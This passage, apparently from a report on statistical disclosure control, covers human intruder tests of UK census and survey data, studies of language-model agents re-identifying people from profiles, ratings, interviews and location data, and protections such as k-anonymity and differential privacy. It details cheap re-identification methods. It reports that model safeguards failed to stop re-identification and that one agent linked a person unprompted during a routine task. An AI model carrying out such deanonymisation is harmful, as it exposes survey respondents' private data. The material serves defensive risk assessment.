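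### What the attack needed

The linkage step linked the detailed records from the solver to names in commercial files when they agreed exactly on block, sex, and age or age group. It used neither machine learning nor the match weights of the Fellegi-Sunter model, and a beginner could program it in an afternoon.

Anyone who pays for a solver licence can also do the harder part. Gurobi solved the reconstruction quickly at its default settings, and the team could check all 6.2 million inhabited blocks for a second solution. An intruder interested in one town would need to solve only a few hundred blocks. The team has published its code, partly so that other statistical offices can test their own tables.

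Outside data improve without any effort by the intruder. The paper reports that commercial and administrative files from around 2020 were much more accurate than those from 2010. If a file listed 80 percent of people at the right address instead of 37.1 percent, an intruder using the same rebuilt records could make more than twice as many correct matches.

Machine learning could still help in the blocks where several solutions fit. The solver picked one at random, but a model trained on other areas could use patterns, such as members of a household usually sharing an ethnicity, to favour the more plausible solution. The team mentions statistical modelling as an improvement it did not try. A learned linkage method could also tolerate a wrong birth year, but it could do much less about a wrong address, because the person's true record is then in another block.

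## Intruder tests with human volunteers

In an intruder test, a statistical office gives volunteers a planned release and asks them to identify people in it using outside data they find themselves. The volunteers name the people they think they have found, and the office checks their claims against its confidential records. This lets the office find out what a curious neighbour could do without the team of specialists and the commercial solver used to rebuild the 2010 US census.

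### How an office runs a test

The test takes place before publication, while the office can still change the data. *Opening up government data while maintaining data privacy* (Tudor, Lowthian and Spicer, 2015) describes the order of steps the ONS recommends. The office asks likely users what they need, chooses the linking variables and looks for rare combinations. Volunteers then try to identify people, and the office uses their attempts to correct its list of linking variables before it merges categories or removes columns.

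Who can take part depends on how sensitive the data are. Students have tested several UK files, but the ONS could not use students to test its 2011 Census tables, which were still unpublished. Everyone who saw the tables needed clearance to handle material marked "Secret", so the ONS recruited its own staff and contractors. Tudor and colleagues report that many were reluctant at first because of their workload. After senior managers backed the exercise, others began to volunteer, and many found it fascinating to look up their own area.

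Each volunteer worked in a secure room with two laptops, one holding the tables and the other connected to the internet, so that nobody could email census data out. The ONS wiped the data after each session and locked the notebooks away. It also warned volunteers that some people-search websites let a person pay to see who has looked them up.

The intruder scenario determines which outside data volunteers may use. The ONS had in mind a member of the public with good web skills, so volunteers could use anything they found online and claim back up to £50 for paid sites. They could look people up one at a time but had no complete file of names. They had about three and a half hours, which the ONS considered a reasonable effort in the legal sense.

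For each claim, the volunteer wrote down a name and address, the table and cell, and how confident they were. The ONS converted confidence given in words into percentages, so "fairly sure" became 60 to 79 percent. Confidence matters because an intruder is most likely to act on the claims they are sure of, and a court is most likely to take those claims seriously.

To check a claim, the ONS found the record behind the cell in the database from which it had made the tables. It then used the record's form number to find a scanned image of the original census form. The claim counted as correct if the name and address on the form matched those the volunteer had given.

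Under this rule, a claim could be wrong even if the cell described the person named. Suppose a volunteer says that the one person counted in a cell is Tom Birch, but the ONS has swapped his household with a similar one that also contains a 58-year-old electrician. The record behind the cell then belongs to the other man. The ONS counted such claims as wrong because anything else the volunteer learned from that record would probably be untrue of Tom Birch.

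The office also needs to decide, preferably before the test, what result would stop the release. Swapped tables contain many true small counts, so some claims will be correct. The ONS therefore looked at the overall share of correct claims, which had to be at least below half. A limit of one correct identification makes more sense for a public file meant to identify nobody. In either case, the office should set a separate limit for high-confidence claims, because a low overall share of correct claims can hide a high share among them.

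### The 2011 Census test

Eighteen people took part, from administrative officers to directors. Only two had much experience of disclosure control. Each received 89 tables for an area they had chosen. Most of the tables covered either a small area with at least 100 residents or a larger one with at least 5,000. Together, the participants made more than 50 claims. No one made more than eight, and two people made none.

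| Volunteer's confidence | In words | Claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | Complete guess | 0% |
| 20–39% | Bit of a guess | 11% |
| 40–59% | Not quite sure | 38% |
| 60–79% | Fairly sure | 67% |
| 80–100% | Absolutely sure | 47% |

Volunteers who were more confident were right more often, up to a point, but those who felt certain were wrong more than half the time. Tudor and colleagues suggest that small numbers may explain the dip in the last row.

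Volunteers were right in 61 percent of their claims about themselves or their family, and in 36 percent of their claims about neighbours. Some who thought they had found themselves were wrong, often because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form. Others guessed a relative's occupation or health wrongly, or misread the table. Some errors also came from swapping and from records the ONS had filled in for people who did not respond.

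Only one claim started from information on the internet, and it was wrong. All the others were about people the volunteer said they knew. Several volunteers found people online but could not match them to a low count in the tables. One used an age from a website, but it did not fit the tables, perhaps because the volunteer forgot to allow for the time since the census.

About 94 percent of claims used the tables for small areas, although these combined only three or four variables. Nearly all of the most-used tables included age and sex. In about one claim in ten, volunteers said the ONS had swapped someone into or out of the area, and a third of these claims were correct. Some volunteers worried about small counts of ethnic or religious groups, but in every such case they had misread the table or swapping had changed the count.

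Very few claims revealed anything the volunteer didn't already know, and some of those were wrong. The ONS was mainly concerned with disclosure of new information, so it concluded that the tables gave enough protection. It also used the results to decide which tables to review before publication.

The test supports that conclusion better for strangers than for neighbours. The breakdown by size of area implies that about 45 percent of all claims were correct. With only about 50 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 59 percent, so the test could not show that most claims would be wrong. The finding on new information is also uncertain, because many volunteers stopped looking for facts once they had recognised someone.

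### The energy-data test

In 2014 the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) prepared a public file on gas and electricity use in 49,815 homes. Postgraduates at Southampton University tested it for a cash prize, but Tudor, Lowthian and Spicer report that they made no correct identifications. The students found the year of each home's energy performance certificate particularly useful, so DECC removed that column. DECC's *National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework Anonymised dataset accompanying documentation* (2014) describes an earlier round, in which government analysts tested the larger dataset behind the file. They recorded their method for each attempt, which showed DECC which columns posed the greatest risk.

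This test probably led DECC to release its file with less detail. Ritchie and Smith say that DECC withheld the file because of false identifications after a test, probably this one. But DECC's documentation, dated July 2014, describes the file as already published, along with one on 4 million homes for researchers who accept a licence. DESNZ, the ministry now responsible for the data, still listed samples of both sizes in June 2026 on its page *National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework (NEED)*. Ritchie and Smith cite a 2014 slide presentation, which may have described a more detailed version and is weaker evidence than DECC's own documents.

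The students also had little chance of finding a home they knew. England and Wales had about 25 million homes, and each had roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being in the file. A student who knew 100 homes well would find 0.2 of them there on average. The test therefore can't show how safe the columns are against someone who knows that a particular home is included.

### Testers who know who took part

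The ONS later commissioned a test of that situation when it was considering whether to open up the Labour Force Survey and the Living Costs and Food Survey, which researchers could use only under licence. In *End User Licence to Open Government Data?*, Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016) reasoned that if anyone could download the files, many respondents would have an acquaintance who knew they had taken part, and no licence would forbid that person from looking for them.

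The testers were researchers at the University of Manchester, not volunteers. The ONS picked 50 cases at random from each survey, leaving out people who had not agreed to further research or who lived near the testers. It supplied names, addresses and phone numbers for the Labour Force Survey, but only addresses for the other survey. The team spent about half a day per case searching the web and bought a commercial marketing file for £1,200. A disclosure-control expert then compared the findings with the survey records by hand. When several records fitted, he could look for a column where they differed and search the web again for that detail.

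This table counts only the cases in which he settled on a single record.

| Survey and outside data | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour Force Survey, web only | 6 | 0 | 100% | 12% |
| Labour Force Survey, web and marketing file | 12 | 2 | 86% | 24% |
| Living Costs and Food Survey, web only | 1 | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| Living Costs and Food Survey, web and neighbourhood code | 14 | 5 | 74% | 28% |

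A column coding the type of neighbourhood made most of the difference in the second survey. Someone who knows how can look up this code from a postcode. But adding outside data did not always help. The team lost two correct matches from the first round when the marketing file contradicted what they had found online.

Across all four rounds, 20 of 22 high-confidence matches (91 percent) were correct. This counts some Labour Force Survey respondents twice, but without the first round, 15 of 17 were still correct. In the census test, the volunteers' most confident claims were right only 47 percent of the time. The surveys had no swapping to mislead the tester, and he knew each target was in the file. His training probably also made him a better judge of his own matches than most intruders would be.

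Elliot and colleagues list reasons why the real risk could be higher. The team would not phone people, visit their homes or set up fake social media accounts, but a malicious intruder might. An intruder with one target could also spend far more than half a day. The survey data were 15 and 27 months older than the outside data, which probably prevented some matches. The ONS concluded that the files were not suitable for open release in their current form.

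### Other tests

Two earlier UK tests by students did find problems. Tudor and colleagues recount that in one, students matched a record in Ministry of Justice reoffending data to an offender named on a local news website. The record was not unique, but they could still infer things about the person's reoffending, and the ministry merged more categories before release. In the other, students found several poorly anonymised datasets already on the government's open data site.

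The ONS also used an intruder test as the last check on a teaching file it published in 2014, which contained 1 percent of the 2011 Census records. The Government Analysis Function says that offices often use such tests when someone makes a freedom-of-information request for a single count. It also suggests them for tables that combine survey and administrative data.

In 2013 Tudor and colleagues believed that no other national statistical office had tested real census data in this way before publication. The German and American experiments on the microcensus, the social security register and SIPP differed because specialists compared whole files instead of searching for people one by one.

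### How much a small test can show

An intruder test gives an office much stronger evidence when volunteers find a problem than when they find nothing. If all of 50 claims are wrong, the true share of correct claims could still be as high as 6 percent. The number of claims also depends on how hard the volunteers try. Tudor and colleagues list the motivation of their volunteers, who all worked for the ONS, as a limitation of the census test.

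The insiders differed from typical intruders in other ways. They understood census categories better than most people would, which probably improved their claims. They also knew that the ONS had swapped households, which may have made them more cautious.

The choice of targets also limits the results. The census volunteers mostly looked for people they knew in areas they knew, so they tested the risk from acquaintances in 18 places. Nobody systematically looked for the most unusual residents elsewhere. The ONS had also left out most tables that closely resembled others, which made it harder to single out a person by subtracting one table from another.

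The office had hoped to give some volunteers several areas and to compare different swapping rates, but this was too much work. An office that tests only one version of a release can't tell whether a little more protection would have helped.

### Which limits software would remove

Labour was the main constraint in these tests, and a program that searches the web and compares records automatically would remove much of it. Elliot and colleagues put the cost of their study at £13 per record, but this covers only data and search fees. The searches took about 190 hours for each survey. At an assumed wage of £20 an hour, that labour would cost £3,800, about three times the price of the marketing file.

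At that wage, each correct match in the Labour Force Survey cost about £420, including the price of the marketing file. Each correct match in the Living Costs and Food Survey, where the team did not use that file, cost about £275. If software cut the search labour by 90 percent, these costs would fall to about £135 and £30.

Software would also remove some limits of the census test. It could read all the published tables for every area, subtract them from one another and pick out the most unusual residents. It would probably misread fewer tables than the volunteers did. An office could also use it to repeat a test at several swapping rates, which the ONS could not afford to do with people.

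Software still couldn't correct an out-of-date web page that is the only source, undo every swap or confirm that a target took part in a survey. It also lacks a neighbour's personal knowledge, which nearly all the census claims depended on. But a neighbour can use the software too, and combine that knowledge with a much longer search than any volunteer made. Offices should therefore stop using three and a half hours of a person's time as the measure of reasonable effort, and base the limit on how much an intruder could afford to spend on automated searching.

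## Language models that search for and match people

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to read and write from vast amounts of text. It can do several parts of an intruder's work that used to need a person. It can pick out identifying details in free text. From the invented survey comment "I came inland when the yard shut and retrained for the buses", a model could infer that the writer is a former shipyard worker who moved inland and now drives a bus. A model can also search by meaning. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then look for the nearest lists, much as distance-based linkage looks for the nearest records. "Drives the buses" would be close to "public transport operator", although the phrases share no words.

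The model can then weigh the evidence for each candidate and rate how likely the match is. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as web search, so that it works as an agent, choosing its own next step until it reaches an answer. An agent can therefore both collect and compare outside data, work that took the researchers who tested the Labour Force Survey about half a day per person.

### Matching pairs of records

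Researchers have tested language models on the same record-matching task as random forests and other classifiers. A program writes each record as text, such as "age 34, sex F, occupation teacher", and the model compares the texts of two records. A bi-encoder turns each record into an embedding separately, so a program can store the embeddings and reuse them for every comparison. A cross-encoder takes both records as input together and returns a score, which is slower because the model must process every pair. A generative matcher also processes both records together but generates its answer as text, such as "yes" or "no".

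In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the three designs in 1,215 training runs on nine datasets. They used a single family of models so that differences between models would not distort the comparison. Cross-encoders consistently beat bi-encoders. Generative matchers did about as well as cross-encoders on most datasets when the training and test records came from the same source. Generative matchers did better mainly when the test records came from a different dataset or had slightly different columns. An intruder who trains a program on artificial matches, or on someone else's, faces the same mismatch between the training records and the records to be matched.

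Language models can also match records without any training on known matches. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) describes a 2023 test on product records in which ChatGPT generally did worse than RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on labelled pairs, but needed no such training. GPT-4 later did especially well. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that a simple instruction with no examples works well, though accuracy can suffer when the instruction misses fine differences between similar records. Doing without labels matters more to an intruder than a few points of accuracy, since 200 labels would have cost £4,000 in the earlier example.

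These results don't show how well language models match people. The nine datasets used by Zhang and colleagues cover products, software, publications, books and films, and between 9 and 42 percent of their pairs are matches. In a real linkage the share may be one in 10,000, which would make precision far lower. Running the model on every pair would also take a lot of computing. In the earlier example of 1,000 names and 10,000 records, an intruder would do better to pick ten candidates per person using match weights or embeddings, so that the model processes 10,000 pairs instead of 10 million.

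### Online profiles

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can link two descriptions of the same person. They found 987 people whose profiles on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the correct matches. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then had their program look for each person's account among about 89,000.

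One model summarised what each account's comments revealed about its owner. A search by meaning produced a shortlist of candidates, and other models chose one or none and rated their confidence. For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 method by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, which compares lists of attributes and gives rare ones more weight. Their version used 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

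| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by meaning | 26% | 4% |
| Search by meaning, then models weigh the shortlist | 54–55% | 36–45% |

The ranges in the last row depend on how much reasoning the final model did. Across their tests, Lermen and colleagues report recall of up to 68 percent at 90 percent precision, compared with near zero for the best method without language models. In the Hacker News test, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55 percent with 89,000, and they project about 45 percent with a million.

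Recall also rises when the two descriptions have more in common. In another test, the researchers took the film comments of 9,781 users of the discussion site Reddit, split each person's comments into two sets and tried to match them using only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3 percent for people whose two sets had one film in common and 48 percent for people with ten or more.

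An intruder usually doesn't know whether the target is in the file. Lermen and colleagues calculated that their method would still find about 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. This claim goes further than their data can support. Among 10 million such searches, 1,000 would have a match, and the method would find 90 of them. To reach 90 percent precision, it could make only 10 false matches, or one per million searches. The researchers tested 5,000 searches that had no match, which is too few to measure such a low rate.

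They also gave an agent with web search descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with names and other unique identifiers removed, and asked it to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, for a recall of 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct match cost between $1.50 and $6. People who link their accounts openly probably care less about anonymity than most, so recall would probably be lower for people who try to hide.

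### Film ratings

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data closer to official microdata, the film ratings that Netflix once released without customers' names for a competition. Each record contains only film numbers, ratings and dates. The researchers drew 1,000 customers at random, and repeated this three times. For each customer they made a second, partial record from a few of the ratings, shifting half of these by one star and every date by up to 21 days. Agents then had to match each partial record to the customer it came from. They could write and run code but could not search the web, and the researchers gave them only general instructions. The researchers knew every correct match because they had made the partial records.

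| Ratings the intruder knows | Classical method, dates within 14 days | Classical method, dates within 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The paper's headline comparison is 79.2 percent for the agents against 56.0 percent for the classical method. The 21-day version of the classical method is a fairer comparison, because the researchers had moved the dates by up to 21 days. With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did no better than either version, and its results varied widely between the three samples. The classical method names no one when its best candidate is not clearly ahead, which may explain part of the gap. With four or more ratings, the agents and the classical method were within a few points of each other. The agents' main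 advantage was that nobody had to design or tune a method for them. The study does not report a cost per person.

Ko and colleagues also gave agents pairs of invented tables, each with ten records. Five of the nine columns were the same, and exactly one person appeared in both tables. When the researchers asked an ordinary business question that needed both tables, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 percent. When they asked the agents to find anyone who appeared in both tables, each model did so in 80 to 100 percent of cases. Tables of ten records, with two rare shared values built in, are weak evidence about large files. But the first result matters to offices that license microdata, because a researcher who gives an agent a licensed file, a customer list and an innocent question could receive an identification that nobody wanted.

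### Interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications. The agent rated its confidence in seven matches as "very high". Li checked those seven interviews against the publications and accepted six matches. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, which works out to less than $2 per accepted match.

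Li had no list of the participants, so the six matches are careful judgements. A matching thesis identifies the interviewee because it has one author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, and judged nine of its eleven claims correct.

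Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to match all 1,250 interviews to people. The first run gave 124 confident answers, but 60 of them pointed to the published dataset instead of a person. After repeated runs, the researchers kept 43 matches, or 3.4 percent of the interviews, mostly cases where the same name came up in at least three of four runs. Repeating the runs removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that a model makes every time. The match rate was higher among scientists than in other professions.

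To measure accuracy, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best setups identified 47 to 48 percent of them, and average recall among confident answers was 51 percent for professors and 6 percent for actors. All these people have public web pages, so the rates would be much lower for the general population. But the models improved quickly. On 143 interviews where at least one setup had identified the person, a small model from April 2025 identified 42 percent of the people and a model from July 2026 identified 95 percent. Safeguards built into the models did not reliably prevent re-identification in these studies.

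Two other results weaken protections that offices rely on. False matches normally protect people because an intruder can't tell which claims are correct, but for six of the setups, keeping only the answers that the model itself rated highly raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. Three models that anyone can download also identified 15 to 28 percent of the people without searching the web, from what they had learned in training. A secure room without internet access would therefore not fully protect well-known people in a file if users could bring in such a model.

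### Location traces and search records

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from phone location data, a kind of microdata. The researchers simulated three weeks of this data around the home and work addresses of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. Using only public web pages and registers, the agents named someone in 19 cases and were right in 18. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. A manual search had shown that only 25 of the volunteers were identifiable from public sources. In 2007, a researcher who looked up drivers' home locations in an online directory could name only about 5 percent of the drivers.

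The agents did well because the simulated traces led to a real building, whose residents they could look up. A travel survey that published exact coordinates would be exposed in the same way. Most survey files give only a district or region, which contains too many homes to look up.

The largest test used data that already had disclosure control. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search records with rival search engines, and the European Commission specified how Alphabet must protect them. The records show only the day, language, broad location and type of device, and at least 1,000 signed-in users must share each combination. The protected file also splits each person's search history into pieces of at most three records.

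d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, spent three weeks trying to find named people in this file. Language models built profiles of 98,501 people, mostly speakers and participants at public events, and looked for searches that fitted them. Alphabet funded the study and checked the claims against its account records, but did not choose the methods. Of 1,972 claims, it confirmed 93 and found 1,118 wrong, and the rest were unclear. The confirmed claims cover 0.094 percent of the people targeted, a figure that would rise to 0.867 percent if every unclear claim were correct. Precision was about 5 percent, counting the unclear claims as wrong.

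With more automation, the team found more people, but its claims were less reliable. When a person reviewed the models' suggestions, 11 percent of the settled claims were correct, and the team identified 0.045 percent of the targets. Without that review, 5 percent of the settled claims were correct, and the team identified 0.122 percent of the targets. The two groups of targets differed, so automation may not explain all of the change in results.

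| Study | People tried | Correct | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct match | How the researchers knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, web agent | 338 | 226 | $1–4 | $1.50–6 | People had linked their own accounts |
| Li | 24 | 6 | under $0.50 | under $2 | Li compared interviews with publications |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 | 18 | $2.24 | $5.35 | Volunteers gave their details |
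| d'Entremont and colleagues | 98,501 | 93 | about €0.10 in staff time | about €105 in staff time | Alphabet checked its accounts |

The first three rows leave out the work of building the program, and the last leaves out computing and Alphabet's checks. A real intruder could not ask Alphabet which 93 claims were right. If checking each claim cost €20, checking them all would add about €424 to the cost of each correct match, bringing it to about €530.

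Lermen and colleagues expected the low rate of false matches in their tests to hold in real attacks. Judging by the search records, this seems to depend on how much each record reveals. A Hacker News account can contain years of comments, while a piece of search history may be a single query.

### Coded microdata

No published test appears to have used a language-model agent to identify people in survey or census microdata. In October 2025 a United Nations meeting of experts held a session on AI and disclosure control. The programme, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence versus Disclosure Control* (2025), lists five talks on subjects such as secure data access and checks on researchers' outputs, but none on the use of language models to identify people. Estimates of the risk to official microdata therefore have to start from tests on other kinds of data.

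These tests suggest that language models improve most on older methods when the data contain prose. On Hacker News comments, they raised recall at 90 percent precision from 0.1 percent to more than 50 percent. On Netflix ratings, which are already coded, they made little difference once the intruder knew four ratings. With coded files, an agent would probably do best by writing and running the same linkage code a specialist would.

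Broad categories limit agents as much as they limit classifiers. If a file gives only sex, ten age bands, ten regions and twenty occupation groups, each combination fits an average of about 10,000 people in a country with 40 million adults. But if a scientist describes their thesis in an interview, that description may fit only one person.

Files with dozens of detailed columns are more exposed because an agent can gather outside data for them cheaply. In the Manchester test of the Labour Force Survey, web searches alone identified six of the 50 known participants. If an agent did as well at $1 to $4 per person, each correct match would cost between $8 and $33. The earlier estimate, using human searchers and a bought marketing file, was about £420 per match.

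It is uncertain whether an agent would do as well. Few web pages show a person's name beside their age, marital status, education and occupation, and volunteers in the 2011 Census test could not match the people they found online to the tables. In another ONS test, on 2021 Census outputs, d'Entremont and colleagues report that 59 of the 81 claims were about the volunteers' family and friends, so personal knowledge mattered there too.

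### Free text, interview archives and small firms

Some official data are much closer to what these studies tested, because surveys often ask people to describe their job or add comments in their own words, and a released file may keep those answers. Removing names from the answers is not enough to prevent re-identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent could link to a person or a small group of people. After a standard program removed names and similar details, agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53, depending on the model. Wen and Li explain that much of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a period of time.

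A survey comment contains far fewer clues than a long interview, but the coded answers in the same record also narrow the search. Suppose those answers fit 10,000 people, and the comment mentions two unrelated details that each apply to one person in 1,000. On average, only 0.01 other people would fit the whole record, so it is almost certainly unique. A language model can recognise those details even if the person's web page describes them in different words.

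Interview archives, which keep transcripts for later research, most closely resemble the Anthropic data. Wen and Li's 3.4 percent is the best available estimate for a mixed group of professionals. The rate should be higher in an archive of interviews with scientists or senior officials, and would probably be much lower among people with little presence online.

Small firms are also easier to look up than households, because a firm's website usually gives its name, products and location together. Breithaupt and Gottschalk reduced each German firm's website to a few indicators. A language model could use the whole site to estimate the firm's industry, size and recent products, but nobody has yet published a test of this. Even with better estimates, most firms in the German file could not be singled out, because few were alone in their group. Firms would be much easier to identify in a file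 with narrow industry codes, exact staff numbers or written descriptions of new products.

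## Choosing protection after a linkage test

After a linkage test counts the correct matches, the office must decide whether to publish the file, change it or withhold it. It should set a limit on correct matches before it sees the result. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation (2023)* describes how agencies long left such decisions to technical staff, with little public debate about how much risk is acceptable. A linkage specialist can estimate how many people a file exposes, but the people accountable for the office should decide what number is acceptable.

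### Finding the columns responsible

To find out which linking variables the correct matches depend on, the tester removes one variable at a time, links the files again and counts the correct matches that remain. If the linkage uses a classifier, the tester needs to retrain it each time, because a model trained with occupation does worse without it than a model that never had it. The tester should also remove related variables together, because removing education alone may change little while occupation is still in the file.

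The search should include columns that nobody has listed as linking variables. The UN's *Disclosure Risk* (2025), a session programme from an expert meeting in Barcelona, describes how Statistics Netherlands judges each variable by its rarity, visibility and searchability. A rare illness that nobody can see or look up is less useful to an intruder than an unusual job listed on a social network.

In an invented example, an office plans to release 10,000 records showing sex, age in single years from 20 to 79, district (ten in all) and occupation group (also ten), with every combination equally likely. The tester has an accurate list of the same 10,000 people and claims one matching record for each person, picking at random where several fit.

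| Version of the file | Possible combinations | Correct claims | People alone in their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 12,000 | 6,785 | 4,346 |
| Without sex | 6,000 | 4,867 | 1,889 |
| Without district, or without occupation | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Without age | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Age in five-year bands | 2,400 | 2,363 | 155 |
| Age in ten-year bands | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Five-year bands, districts merged in pairs | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2 |

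Age matters most, so the office tries wider age bands. Ten-year bands cut the correct claims by more than 80 percent and leave almost nobody as the only person in their group, but they make some estimates less accurate. Suppose 20 percent of people aged 60 to 64 have a long-term illness, 30 percent of those aged 65 to 69 and 40 percent of those aged 70 or over. The true rate for people aged 65 or over is 36.7 percent. A researcher who sees only a 60 to 69 band, with its average of 25 percent, would estimate 35 percent.

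Five-year bands allow an exact answer to that question but leave 155 people exposed. Also merging the districts in pairs gives the same protection as ten-year bands and keeps the boundary at 65, but makes the file less useful to anyone studying a single district. The choice between these two versions depends on what people will use the file for, which the linkage test doesn't measure.

In both versions, 12 percent of claims are still correct, which is above the 5 to 9 percent limit used for some medical releases. But this tester knew everyone was in the file. If the records were a 1 percent sample and the intruder didn't know who had taken part, each combination would fit about 833 people, so a match would be right about one time in 833.

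The office then tests the new version with a retrained model, on people whose data it did not use to choose the protection. It should also try a second linkage method. An office that tries twenty versions against one program is likely to choose one that happens to work against that program but may not work against others.

### Coarser categories and k-anonymity

Wider categories protect well against learned linkage because no classifier can separate identical records. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) stress in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that k-anonymity's 1 in k limit on the chance of re-identification is meaningful at every value of k. But this limit covers only the columns the office has grouped, which was the Italian regulator's objection to IQVIA's file.

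A program that widens categories as little as possible can reveal some of the detail it removes. Suppose the office wants groups of at least two, and the only two records aged 34 both show the district as "Eastbrook or Hillside". If both people lived in the same district, the program would not have needed to widen the category, so one must live in each. In some files, deductions like this recover the original values.

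Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that hardly anyone uses minimal widening, because it is hard to compute, and that nobody can undo suppression or averaging within groups this way. They also propose a better definition, probabilistic k-anonymity, which requires that an intruder who knows the release, the anonymization method and any outside file has at most a 1 in k chance of linking a person correctly. An office can check a file against this definition with a linkage test, although passing the test doesn't rule out a better linkage method.

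Attribute disclosure needs a separate rule. An office can require each group to contain several different confidential values (l-diversity), or to have a mix of values close to that of the whole file (t-closeness). A group can satisfy l-diversity and still reveal a lot about its members. If 1 percent of people have a disease, a group in which half the members have it meets a requirement of two different values, but an intruder's estimate of each member's chance of having the disease rises from 1 to 50 percent.

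### Noise and rank swapping

The same amount of noise protects a file with few variables much better than one with many. Suppose an office adds noise to every figure in a file of 1,000 records, and the noise has the same standard deviation as the variable itself. An intruder with the original figures links each released record to the nearest person. If the file has ten unrelated, bell-shaped variables, about 25 of the other 999 people will be closer to a given record than its true owner is. With 30 variables the expected number is 0.3, so the nearest person is usually the right one. An intruder who uses machine learning to weight the columns does better still if the office added more noise to some columns than to others.

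An intruder can attack rank swapping without training a model. Suppose the office swaps each value with one no more than 50 places away among 1,000 records. An intruder who knows this limit can list the roughly 101 people whose true value lies within 50 places of the released one, and the right person is always on that list. If the variables are unrelated, about one stranger in ten appears on each list. With three variables, about one stranger is on all the lists, and with four, the right person is usually the only one left. Ordinary nearest-neighbour linkage does not use the swap limit. An office can weaken the attack by letting a few values move much farther, so that the intruder can never rule anyone out for certain.

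Machine learning may be able to recognise a method from its results, so keeping the limit secret would help less than it seems to. In some secure research centres, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) lets researchers add noise to population counts with code it supplies. Staff who check the results can't easily tell whether a researcher used the right method and settings. *Machine learning methods to detect Correct Perturbation* (Trace, 2025), which Iain Dove of the ONS presented at the Barcelona meeting, describes a possible solution. The ONS trained six kinds of classifier, including random forests and gradient boosting, on 5,000 artificial outputs, half of them correctly perturbed.

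Trace proposes the tool for checking researchers' work. An intruder could train a similar model on examples they made themselves to find out how a statistical office had protected a file, then choose a distance measure to suit. If the office had added noise, the model could help the intruder recognise it but would not remove it.

### Synthetic records

Hu and Bowen explain that a partially synthetic file still has one record for each respondent, so an intruder can link its records to other data. In a fully synthetic file, a model generates every value, so no record belongs to a real person. The main danger is then that records with a person's characteristics reveal something true about that person.

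Decision trees are a popular way to generate synthetic data. The program sorts the real records into small groups and draws each synthetic value from the real values in a group. If three people in one group all have the same diagnosis, every synthetic person in that group gets it too. In *Buyer Beware*, Latner, Drechsler and Neunhoeffer (2025) tested risk measures on simulated and public data protected this way. They found that common measures may fail to detect disclosures and sometimes misrepresent the risk. They also found that decision-tree models may compromise privacy while keeping the statistics accurate.

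A survey of quality of life in Poland shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data (2024)* took 5,000 records and four linking variables: sex, age, region and size of place. Just over 50 percent of the original records were unique on these, but only about 16 percent were unique in both the original and the synthetic file. *Privacy risk from synthetic data (2024)* used the same survey to ask what an intruder could learn about depression:

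| Condition | Share of original records |
|---|---|
| The person's combination appears in the synthetic file | 64% |
| All synthetic records with that combination have the same depression score | 33% |
| That score is the person's real one | about 9% |

An intruder who sees the 33 percent doesn't know which quarter or so of these apparent disclosures are right. Some of the 9 percent would probably be right even for people who never took part, because many people share a score. The office can measure how often this happens with records held out of the model, as Anonymeter does.

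This measure counts only exact matches on four variables. An intruder could also train a machine-learning classifier on the synthetic file to predict depression from every other column, so the office should test that attack too.

### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against any linkage method, even one nobody has invented yet. The office chooses a number called the privacy budget, written ε. Adding or removing one person's record can then make any possible result at most e^ε times as likely.

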